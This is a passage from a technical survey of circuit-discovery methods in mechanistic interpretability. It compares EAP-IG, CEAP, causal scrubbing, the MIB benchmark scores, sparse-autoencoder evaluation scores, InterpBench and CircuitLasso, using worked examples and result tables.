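The choice of which edges to keep during the test had an even larger effect. A strict test keeps only the selected edges, while a lenient one keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected edge. For the edges shared by all five conditions, accuracy was higher under the lenient test, by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B. The node tests that Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues used resemble the lenient test, since they keep all edges among the chosen nodes.

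### More stable is not more faithful

EAP-IG has the same instability as ACDC, and Wu and colleagues traced part of it to the way it scores edges. EAP-IG gives every step from the corrupted input to the clean one the same weight, but equal steps at the input don't produce equal steps inside the model. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change that happens in that step:

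$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ of the $K$ steps, and $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to it.

EAP-IG can rank a less important activation above a more important one. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 1/3, then to 4/3 and then to 5/3, and the gradient in these three steps is 1, 0 and 1. CEAP gives its true effect, 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2/3 by the total change of 5/3 and gets 10/9. Both methods correctly give 1 for a second activation that moves evenly from 0 to 3 with a constant gradient of 1/3, so EAP-IG ranks the first activation above it.

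Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four models and three tasks, including agreement. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 sentence pairs, used each sample to find a circuit for each sentence template, and measured how much the four circuits for the same template overlapped. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they were not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP's circuits were more faithful on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive.

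Both methods score an edge while the whole model moves from one input to the other. The faithfulness test instead freezes most of the edges at their corrupted values, so the remaining edges operate under conditions that neither method covers. Getting the same circuit twice shows that the search is repeatable, but both results could contain the same error.

Changing the sentence template has a larger effect than drawing new sentences. In GPT-2 small, agreement circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups with almost no edges in common. Wu and colleagues took the circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". The score was the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. On the second sentence, the full model scored 0.120 and the circuit found for that sentence scored 0.072. The first sentence's circuit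 scored −0.224, which means it gave the wrong form a higher probability than the right one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that different circuits are interchangeable, changed the words of the prompt but kept its structure, whereas these two sentences differ in grammar. That may explain why the results seem to conflict. The borrowed circuit is also a single example, found from one sentence. Together the studies suggest that neither high nor low overlap reliably shows whether a circuit will work on new inputs, and that the only way to find out is to run it on them. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits of attention heads and feed-forward layers, and leave open whether circuits of sparse features vary as much.

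### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use a stricter form of mean ablation. They trained small transformers with nearly all weights set to zero on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they used an optimiser to search for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at or below a target. They froze every node outside the circuit at its mean activation over the whole training distribution.

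This removes most of what the task's prompts have in common, such as the fact that a string is open, so the circuit has to supply that information. An average over those prompts would preserve it. The circuits were still about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and think that full confidence will require some variant of causal scrubbing. This method, developed at Redwood Research, tests whether each node represents what researchers think it does. If a node detects plural subjects and nothing else, its activation on "The girls" should be interchangeable with its activation on "The doctors". The experimenter makes many such swaps at random, both inside and outside the circuit, and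 checks whether the output stays the same. If the node also carries information about the specific noun, and later layers use it, the swap may change the output and reveal that the interpretation was wrong. An ordinary faithfulness test doesn't change the nodes inside the circuit, so it can't detect a wrong interpretation of a node.

The full method takes a lot of computation because it treats every path through the model separately. A model with 12 layers has 24 attention and feed-forward blocks, and a path can go through or around each one. That gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths even before counting attention heads separately. Miller and colleagues left path-based tests out of their experiments for this reason.

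Gao and colleagues also tested an explanation by using it to predict a mistake. One of their circuits determines whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This kind of test doesn't depend on the choice of ablation. But the researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they had chosen the tasks for those circuits because they looked simple.

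### Are the scores for autoencoders any better?

A sparse feature circuit also depends on the quality of its SAEs, and the scores researchers use to choose between SAEs have problems too. Chanin's audit covered two scores based on the work of Marks and colleagues: Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which automates SHIFT, and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). TPP measures whether ablating the features most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for the others.

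In one test, Chanin scored the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how far apart two single runs must be for the difference to be statistically reliable.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
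| sae-probes, 5 features used | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

With 50 features, a single run could distinguish two SAEs on TPP only if their scores differed by almost as much as the average score.

With 500 features ablated, both SCR and TPP fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. With 10 features ablated, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs in the main comparison. On synthetic data, where the true features are known, better SAEs got lower SCR scores when many features were ablated. Noise is a smaller problem, since averaging several runs would reduce it. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs from three random seeds each, and with 5 or 10 features ablated, a different design had the highest SCR score for each seed.

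These results count against the automatic scores more than against the original SHIFT experiment, because in that experiment people chose the features by reading them, and ablating random features had no effect. Given the audit, though, a researcher who picks an SAE by its SCR score, hoping for better circuits, may end up with a worse SAE.

The most reliable score in the audit was sae-probes, which trains simple classifiers on a few features at a time and covers 113 datasets, compared with two for SCR. Even this score did poorly at separating similar designs. It measures whether a few features are enough to classify a text, which doesn't show that the language model uses those features.

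## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A circuit's score can depend on the inserted value, the level of detail and the size of the circuit, so researchers can compare methods fairly only if they all make the same choices. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues presented at the 2025 ICML conference, fixes these choices for two kinds of method. One track is for methods that find circuits, and the other is for methods that locate a single intermediate quantity inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. SAE features appear only in the second track, where they did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation vector.

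### Tasks, models and hidden test data

MIB has four main tasks. Each input has a fixed counterfactual partner, which supplies the values for resample ablation.

| Task | Example | Partner in the circuit track |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | A sentence that introduces Nick and John, then breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to" | The second "Nick" becomes "John" |
| Arithmetic | The sum of 27 and 64 is | Different numbers |
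| Multiple choice (MCQA) | Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat? (four options) | Different answer letters or order |
| Science questions (ARC) | How does a tiger get stripes? (four options) | Different answer letters or order |

IOI is the task from Wang and colleagues. In MCQA, the prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to find the right option. ARC requires knowledge and has an easy and a challenging version. The benchmark does not include subject-verb agreement.

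The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth, very small model was trained to contain a known circuit. The benchmark excludes pairs of model and task where the model can't do the task (GPT-2 small gets 6% of the MCQA questions right). Eleven pairs remain if addition and subtraction count as one task.

Researchers find and tune their circuits on public data. The benchmark also has a private test set to guard against tuning to the test, and researchers can use it only by uploading their results. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that never occur in the public data. The MCQA test sets have only 50 questions each, so small differences in scores on that task mean little.

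### From edge scores to two areas

Entrants to the circuit track can submit either an importance score for each edge or node, or nine ready-made circuits. If they submit scores, the benchmark builds the nine circuits by keeping the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges. The full model serves as the tenth point.

The nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers. If a circuit keeps a node, all of that node's outgoing edges count toward the circuit's size. A circuit can also keep only some coordinates of a node's output vector, in which case each outgoing edge counts as the matching fraction of an edge. For example, if a circuit keeps 192 of the 768 coordinates of an MLP's output in GPT-2 small, each edge from that MLP counts as a quarter of an edge.

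Faithfulness $f$ is the same fraction that Marks and colleagues use, with the logit difference between the original input's answer and the partner's answer as the metric. Mueller and colleagues plot it against the share of edges $k$ and compute two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better, even above 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit is from matching the model, so 0 is ideal and overshooting is as bad as falling short. Since there are only ten points, the calculation joins them with straight lines. For its own experiments on MIB (2026), *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* writes this as a sum over the segments of the curve, multiplying each segment's width by the average of the values at its two ends.

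Here are two invented methods whose circuits are equally good up to 5% of the edges:

| Edges kept | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Between 20% and 50%, method A has an average faithfulness of 1.5, which is 0.5 above the ideal value of 1. Over this width of 0.3, that adds 0.45 to its CPR and 0.15 to its CMD. Over the whole curve, A has the better (higher) CPR, 1.29 against 0.98 for B, but B has the better (lower) CMD, 0.02 against 0.33 for A.

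In practice, CPR and CMD are measured on different circuits. Mueller and colleagues build the CPR circuits from the edges with the highest positive scores, which help the model do the task. For CMD, they rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so the circuits also include edges that work against the right answer.

Both areas give very little weight to small circuits. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the edges makes up less than a hundredth of the total width, while the range from 50% to 100% makes up half. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 1% and were perfect from 2% onward would have a CMD of 0.014, close to the best scores on the benchmark. Yet Hanna and colleagues were aiming for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, and a person could hardly read a larger one. The MIB paper's illustration of the two scores has a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes small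 circuits look far more important than they are in the calculation.

### Which search methods do best

The next table averages the published public-test scores over the eleven combinations.

| Search method | Mean CMD (lower is better) | Mean CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.39 | 0.59 |
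| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |

Random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25 because of how the area is calculated. Even if every circuit up to half the size of the model scores 0, the area under the line from there to the full model, which scores 1, is 0.25.

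EAP-IG on inputs, the method from Hanna and colleagues, ranks first on both averages. Its lead over plain EAP on CMD is small, and EAP beats it on the two hardest tasks for Llama, MCQA (0.09 against 0.14) and the challenging ARC questions (0.18 against 0.22). EAP-IG on activations, which follows the approach of Marks and colleagues, needs more computation.

The information flow routes method uses no interventions. It keeps an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, but this resemblance is a poor guide to which edges matter. The node methods score individual coordinates of the output vectors, the kind of "neuron" that Arora and colleagues criticised as a weak baseline.

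Mueller and colleagues also tested uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask. It gives each edge a probability of staying in the circuit and trains these probabilities to keep the output distribution close to the full model's while using few edges. On IOI, it reached a CMD of 0.03 in both GPT-2 small and Qwen. On MCQA in Qwen, its CMD was 0.20, compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG on inputs. The method needed too much memory for the larger models.

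Patching each edge in turn, which measures its effect exactly instead of estimating it, gave the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02) but a poor one in Qwen (0.49). Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may partly explain the poor result. They also point out that the effect of ablating one edge can be a bad guide to the effect of ablating thousands at once.

Searches that use counterfactual values do better than those that use mean ablation partly because MIB always scores circuits with counterfactual values. A benchmark that scored with mean ablation might rank the two versions of EAP differently.

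The benchmark has no completeness score for the four ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues considered using the faithfulness of the circuit's complement, but rejected it because ablating only part of a mechanism can ruin performance.

### The shared task and the leaderboard

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran a competition based on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

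Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods into ensembles. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses the scores from EAP-IG on inputs to initialize a slower method that learns a mask. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

Arad and colleagues report the entries' scores on the private test, but the baseline scores they list beside them match MIB's public-test scores. The table below therefore uses the private-test baselines from the MIB paper.

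| CPR on the private test | EAP-IG on inputs | Hybrid ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.89 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Qwen | 1.73 | 1.88 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 1.61 | 1.19 |

The ensemble wins on IOI but loses on MCQA, where it had narrowly won in the shared-task table (1.19 to 1.16). A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, favour the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does. The hybrid gained little on CMD, where its score for GPT-2 small was 0.03, the same as the baseline.

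A second team improved the way edges are chosen after scoring. They recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and filled the rest with the edges whose scores were largest in absolute value. They also replaced the usual greedy construction with integer programming. These changes gave some of the best CMD scores, including 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but a poor 0.45 on MCQA in Llama. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Their method did well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.24, but badly in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner.

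Later work shows that CPR and CMD can diverge widely. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own search method with a rival on twelve combinations and finds that the rival's higher CPR comes mostly from overshoot. Its reported totals give an average CMD of about 0.24 for the new method and 0.92 for the rival. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies both scores to tasks including subject-verb agreement, which is not in MIB, and gets results comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

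Arora and colleagues tested RelP on Llama 3.1 with three random seeds. RelP had the lowest CMD on three of the five tasks and the second lowest on the other two. The researchers took the other methods' scores from the MIB paper, so these ranks are against the original baselines, not the entries on MIB's public leaderboard.

A rank on that leaderboard would need some interpretation anyway. The leaderboard has separate tabs for CPR and CMD, and it recomputes the averages when a visitor selects particular models or tasks. Many entries cover only a few combinations of model and task, so the order can change with the selection. Besides the plain average, the leaderboard shows one that applies an S-shaped function to each score first, so that no single column dominates. This function turns a CPR of 1 into 0.73 and a CPR of 3.2 into 0.96, which reduces the reward for overshooting but doesn't remove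 it.

### Swapping one variable between inputs

The second track begins with a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. For example, a model might add two numbers by working out whether the units digits produce a carry and then adding any carry to the tens. The task is to find where in the model the carry is represented, and which features of the activation represent it.

Take 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. The first needs a carry and the second does not. If we set the carry in the hypothesis to 0, it predicts 32 instead of 42. The experimenter makes the corresponding change in the language model:

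1. Run the model on 30 + 47 and record the activation vector at a chosen layer and token.
2. Convert the vector into features, using a function that can be reversed.
3. Run the model on 17 + 25, replace only the features that supposedly represent the carry, and convert the result back into an activation.
4. Check whether the model now answers 32.

The score is the percentage of input pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues use only pairs where the model originally gets both inputs right.

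The multiple-choice task treats the position of the right option and its letter as separate variables. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option in the base prompt and the second in another prompt, which uses different letters. Swapping in the other prompt's position should make the model give the letter of the second option in the base prompt. Swapping in the other prompt's answer letter should make the model give that letter. A method that mixes up the two variables will fail one of these tests. In RAVEL, another task in this track, the model has to give a city's continent, country or language, and the test is whether a method can change one of these without changing the others.

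The table shows scores averaged over layers. "Coordinates" are the ordinary dimensions of the residual stream. DAS (distributed alignment search) learns new directions for each variable.

| Variable | Gemma: coordinates | Gemma: SAE | Gemma: DAS | Llama: coordinates | Llama: SAE | Llama: DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, position | 63 | 51 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 77 |
| MCQA, answer | 84 | 73 | 95 | 86 | 80 | 94 |
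| ARC (easy), position | 63 | 54 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 74 |
| ARC (easy), answer | 82 | 70 | 88 | 85 | 74 | 88 |
| Addition, carry | 42 | 42 | 56 | 47 | 38 | 54 |
| RAVEL, continent | 66 | 64 | 75 | 68 | 64 | 75 |
| RAVEL, country | 53 | 49 | 57 | 53 | 50 | 58 |
| RAVEL, language | 54 | 53 | 62 | 58 | 55 | 63 |

SAE features score lower than coordinates in 15 of the 16 comparisons and tie in the other. If we count only each method's best layer, SAE features score one point higher than coordinates for continent and language in Gemma. DAS has the highest average every time. The carry is hard for all the methods, perhaps because the models don't add by carrying.

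### Is the comparison fair to autoencoders?

DAS has an obvious advantage over SAEs because it learns its directions from examples of the variable it will be tested on. An SAE learns its dictionary from general text, with no information about which variables, such as carries or continents, will be tested. Mueller and colleagues find it unsurprising that DAS performs better.

This reply doesn't explain why SAE features do worse than coordinates, because neither set was learned for the task, and in both cases the researchers trained a mask on the same examples to select the relevant ones. The gap is just as wide on ARC, where the researchers trained Gemma's masks on about 9,000 examples, as on MCQA, which has only about 100 training examples. A shortage of training data therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap either, although an SAE's mask is harder to learn from little data because an SAE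 has many more features than the activation has coordinates.

When the experimenter swaps SAE features, the error term keeps its value from the base input. If the error term contains part of the variable, that part still pushes the model toward the original answer, which lowers the SAE's score. In a sparse feature circuit, by contrast, error terms can raise the score.

The score also gives no credit for using few features. Mask training included no penalty for size, so a mask could keep a large share of the coordinates. Even DAS uses half the dimensions of the residual stream for the answer variable. Marks and colleagues found that a behaviour depends on far fewer features than coordinates, and MIB's results don't contradict this, because the benchmark doesn't measure how many are used. The results do show that a dictionary gives no advantage in isolating a variable that researchers can already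 name. This track doesn't test whether SAEs help people discover variables nobody has thought of.

Supervised methods have since improved. The only team in this track of the shared task added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised the score for continents in Llama from 75 to 84. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find a variable that the model does not use.

### What "does well on MIB" can mean

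MIB tests sparse features only in the causal-variable track, in Gemma and Llama, on the eight variables in the table above. Each test swaps features in one residual stream vector at a time, so it doesn't cover edges or features in different layers that have to work together.

The circuit track includes edges but no dictionary features. Its rule for counting size covers components and the coordinates of their outputs, but doesn't define how to count an SAE with tens of thousands of features and an error term. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that splitting MLPs into sparse features first might lead to better circuits.

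No result therefore supports a claim that sparse feature circuits do well on MIB. The good scores of EAP-IG on activations support the way Marks and colleagues estimate importance, but they come from graphs of attention heads and feed-forward layers. RelP's scores also don't show whether neurons or features make better nodes. To test a sparse feature circuit on MIB's tasks, someone would first have to decide how many edges to count for each feature and each error term.

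## Tests against circuits whose structure is known

If researchers already know which circuit a model uses, they can check a discovered circuit edge by edge. They don't have to choose an ablation or decide how much faithfulness is enough, because every edge that a method misses or wrongly adds counts as an error. But it is hard to get a correct reference circuit. Researchers found some reference circuits by hand in ordinary trained models. Others come from models that researchers built or trained to contain a particular circuit.

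### Circuits found by hand

The most common hand-found reference is the circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked this reference by resampling one node at a time and counting how often the model's output changed. On average, the output changed 2.8% of the time for nodes in the circuit and 0.9% for nodes outside it, but some nodes outside the circuit changed the output more often than some inside. Resampling the first feed-forward layer changed the output 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not study that layer, so the reference leaves it out, and a search method that correctly includes it could lose points.

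The effects inside the circuit may be small because several heads do the same job, and the others compensate when one fails. This makes it hard to say which heads belong in the reference. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that search methods recover different parts of the IOI circuit depending on the metric, and that none recovers all of it. Without a more reliable reference, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to flaws in the methods.

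### Sparse codes for attention heads

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, made an early attempt to find circuits with SAEs, using circuits found by hand as references. They looked for attention heads that behave differently when a model can do a task and when it can't. For indirect object identification (IOI), a positive example begins with Elon and Sam and ends with "Elon gave the model to". In the negative example, a third person, Andrej, gives the model, so the answer could be Elon or Sam.

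They recorded the output of every head, averaged over the tokens, and trained a small SAE on ten examples. It had 200 features, fewer than the 768 dimensions of a head's output, so it compressed the activations instead of expanding them. For each head and each example, they kept only the index of the most active feature, which they call a code. A head's score is the share of its distinct codes that occur only on positive examples. Suppose a head produces codes 7, 7 and 12 on three positive examples and 3, 3 and 7 on three negative ones. Of the three distinct codes, only 12 is unique to the positive examples, so the score is 1/3. The method then puts the highest-scoring heads in the circuit, without ablating anything.

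O'Neill and Bui measured agreement with the reference circuits by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen head in the reference circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen head outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. With the same settings for every task, their method had an AUC of 0.85 for IOI, 0.83 for choosing a year later than a given one, and 0.92 for completing the documentation of a Python function. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, scored 0.78, 0.77 and 0.94 on these tasks in its better-known form with resampled activations.

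A much simpler method came close on two of the tasks. O'Neill and Bui scored each head by the size of the difference between its average activations on positive and negative examples. With about 500 examples, this gave an AUC of 0.80–0.85 on IOI and the year task, although it did worse on the Python task as they added examples. The SAE's main advantage on IOI may therefore be that it needs less data.

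The year task also shows that errors measured against a hand-found reference are hard to interpret. The reference circuit has 9 attention heads and the circuit from the SAE has 29, so at least 20 count as errors. But the larger circuit comes closer to the full model, which gives valid years 77.0 percentage points more probability than invalid ones, compared with 76.5 for the larger circuit and 71.3 for the reference. The additional heads may be unnecessary, or the reference may be incomplete. In the Python task, the method left out two heads that are in the original reference, but a later study had already concluded that these heads were irrelevant.

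The nodes in these circuits are whole attention heads, and the SAE only helps select them, so none of this tests a sparse feature circuit in the sense of Marks and colleagues. O'Neill and Bui also have a version they call edge-level, which counts codes that occur together in two heads, but it still outputs a list of heads.

### Models built to contain a circuit

Compiled models avoid an incomplete reference. The compiler Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the purpose of every part is known. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer of this kind to compare types of ablation.

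O'Neill and Bui tested their method on four compiled models, including one that reverses lists and one that sorts them, and got an AUC of 1.0 on each. A compiled model has only one task, so no ordinary input would switch its circuit off. They instead made negative examples by setting the active parts of the attention heads to zero and adding noise to the inactive parts, using the known weights to tell which was which. This made the test too easy, because the method had to detect a difference that they had created from those weights.

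Compiled models are also very unlike ordinary ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs, using three losses:

1. The new model has to give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. When the researchers replace a value in the compiled model with its value on another input, and do the same to the matching part of the new model, both models have to respond alike.
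3. When they replace the value of a part that should not belong to the circuit, the answer has to stay the same.

The third loss, which they added to an earlier training method, penalises the new model if replacing the value of a node outside the circuit changes the answer. For example, suppose the program computes $3x + 2$ and the new model adds the outputs of three nodes, which compute $3x + 2$, $x$ and $-x$. The last two cancel, so the model satisfies the first two losses. But the second node is supposed to be outside the circuit, and replacing its value alone changes the answer.

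The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers. The main test set consists of 16 of these, which have compiled programs. The tasks include removing repeated tokens and detecting spam keywords. Another model performs IOI with a simplified version of the circuit from Wang and colleagues. This model has only six layers and a width of 64, so a good result on it does not show that a method works on GPT-2.

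Even these circuits are known only with respect to a particular type of ablation. In the main models, resampling a single node outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, but setting one to zero changed it every time in the worst case. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit at once left accuracy on the classification tasks between 63% and 100%. The correct circuit can therefore fail a faithfulness test. One likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues trained the main models with a third loss that replaced only one outside node at a time. In later models, they replaced many together.

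On the main models, ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the known edges about equally well, while plain EAP did much worse. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, perhaps because they had trained each model until it made no errors. Such small gradients put EAP at a disadvantage that it may not have in ordinary models.

The benchmark also has fewer than 86 distinct circuits. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, excluded one released model as defective and another 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight models they kept. They trained a graph neural network on some of the known circuits and tested it on 16 unseen cases, where it reached a median AUC of 0.946 for edges. They limit their conclusions to models of this kind because there is no established way to get a unique or provably correct reference circuit for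 an ordinary transformer.

InterpBench doesn't test SAEs. Each of its models performs one task and has so few true features that Gupta and colleagues did not expect an SAE experiment to be informative.

### CircuitLasso: edges from regression

Attribution methods need gradients, and exact tests need interventions. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a method that uses neither. CircuitLasso only observes activations and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. On InterpBench, it works as follows:

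1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, record the activations of its attention heads and feed-forward layers, and average them over the tokens.
2. Sort the activations by when the model computes them.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts each activation from those at earlier locations, with a penalty on large coefficients.
4. Use the coefficients that remain to decide which components have an edge between them.

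Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per recorded number and one column per prompt. The regression looks for the matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\lVert X - A^\top X \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the sum of squared prediction errors, and the right-hand term is a sparsity penalty like an SAE's, but applied to the regression coefficients. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso. Without a further constraint, every activation could perfectly predict itself, so CircuitLasso fixes a coefficient at zero unless it leads from an earlier location to a later one. This also rules out cycles.

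The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes through the language model, but the regression adds computing time that grows roughly with the square of the number of locations. Yin and colleagues derive a condition under which CircuitLasso is sure to be faster than EAP-IG if prompts are long enough. For GPT-2 small with 24 locations and an optimisation tolerance of 0.0001, their formula gives a minimum of about 32 tokens. CircuitLasso may still be faster on shorter prompts, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

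### Counting wrong edges

Yin and colleagues score each circuit by its structural Hamming distance from the reference, which is the number of edges to add or remove to make the two graphs identical. Suppose the reference has four nodes and the edges A→B, B→C and C→D. If a method returns A→B, A→C and C→D, it has missed B→C and added A→C, so the distance is 2. A graph with only A→B also has a distance of 2, although it never reaches D. A graph with no edges has a distance of 3, so a low distance can mean very little when the reference is small.

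This matters for InterpBench, where nine of the 16 main circuits have only two edges. The table shows the published results alongside the score of an empty graph. "Edges found" is the share of reference edges that a method recovered, averaged over the 16 cases.

| Method | Distance, 16 cases | Distance with IOI | Edges found | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 3.31 | – | 0% | – |
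| EAP | 3.08 | 3.61 | 30% | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 2.19 | 2.98 | 49% | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 2.35 | 3.16 | 40% | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.06 | 2.84 | – | about 60 |

CircuitLasso is three times as fast as EAP-IG and about as accurate, as Yin and colleagues set out to show. But neither method is very accurate. CircuitLasso beats an empty graph by only about one edge per case, and does worse than an empty graph on three of the 16 cases. Its average distance is the same as EAP-IG's on 12 cases and higher on the other four. The averages imply that on IOI the distance was about 16 for both methods and 12 for plain EAP, so the ranking from the small programs did not hold even on a slightly larger circuit.

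### Feature circuits without a reference

A method that needs little compute is useful mainly because it can be applied to SAE features, which are too numerous for many intervention-based searches. Yin and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small with sentences from CoLA, a dataset of 10,657 sentences that linguists labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. They used SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of each layer. One regression predicted each layer's features from the previous layer's, and another predicted the label from the last layer's features.

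The resulting graph is easy to read. Features for words ending in "-self" form a chain from layer 8 to layer 12. In "He said that himself was hungry", the last feature in the chain has an activation of 1.35 at "himself", and 0 if "him" replaces it. However, the graph also connects a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this connection a spurious correlation and suspect that the two ideas occur together in the data.

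The prediction at the top of the graph is weak. The regression classified 72.8% of the test sentences correctly, but a version with its coefficients shrunk almost to zero still got 69.1% right. Most of the accuracy evidently comes from most sentences being acceptable, so little of it is left for the graph to explain.

Yin and colleagues tested the feature circuits by ablating nodes and by ablating edges. They ablated the nodes in GPT-2 itself and got faithfulness and completeness scores similar to those of circuits found with Marks and colleagues' method, with the error terms removed from both. To ablate an edge, they set its coefficient in the regression to zero and recomputed the regression's prediction. This shows which coefficients the regression relies on, but it can't show that GPT-2 uses the connection, because the test doesn't involve GPT-2.

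The InterpBench scores can't fill this gap. They measure how well CircuitLasso finds edges between attention heads and feed-forward layers in tiny models with known circuits. Nobody has a reference graph for SAE features in GPT-2, and the regression problem is much harder there. CircuitLasso has to choose among 32,768² (about a billion) possible edges between two layers, using only 8,551 training sentences.

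The last experiment repeats SHIFT, in which people remove gender-related features from a classifier of professions. The table gives accuracy on the balanced data after retraining, and the time needed without the human judgements.

| Model | SHIFT | CircuitLasso | SHIFT, seconds | CircuitLasso, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 93.1% | 94.2% | 356 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.2% | 95.1% | 477 | 73 |
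| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% | 96.9% | 1,056 | 125 |

CircuitLasso is six to eight times as fast. But in this experiment it predicts the profession directly from the features of a single layer, which is the same as training a sparse linear classifier, so there are no edges between features to test. Yin and colleagues present the experiment as showing that the method is useful, and attribute the small gain in accuracy to finer control over individual SAE features, not to learning a circuit.

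### Can observed activations show causation?

Suppose a node $u$ is 1 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones. A later node $v$ copies $u$, and a still later node $w$ is computed as $2u$. If the regression includes $v$ but not $u$, it fits $w = 2v$ and adds an edge from $v$ to $w$. This edge is false, because setting $v$ to 0 by hand would leave $w$ unchanged. Including $u$ as well wouldn't show which node $w$ depends on, because $u$ and $v$ always have the same value and predict $w$ equally well.

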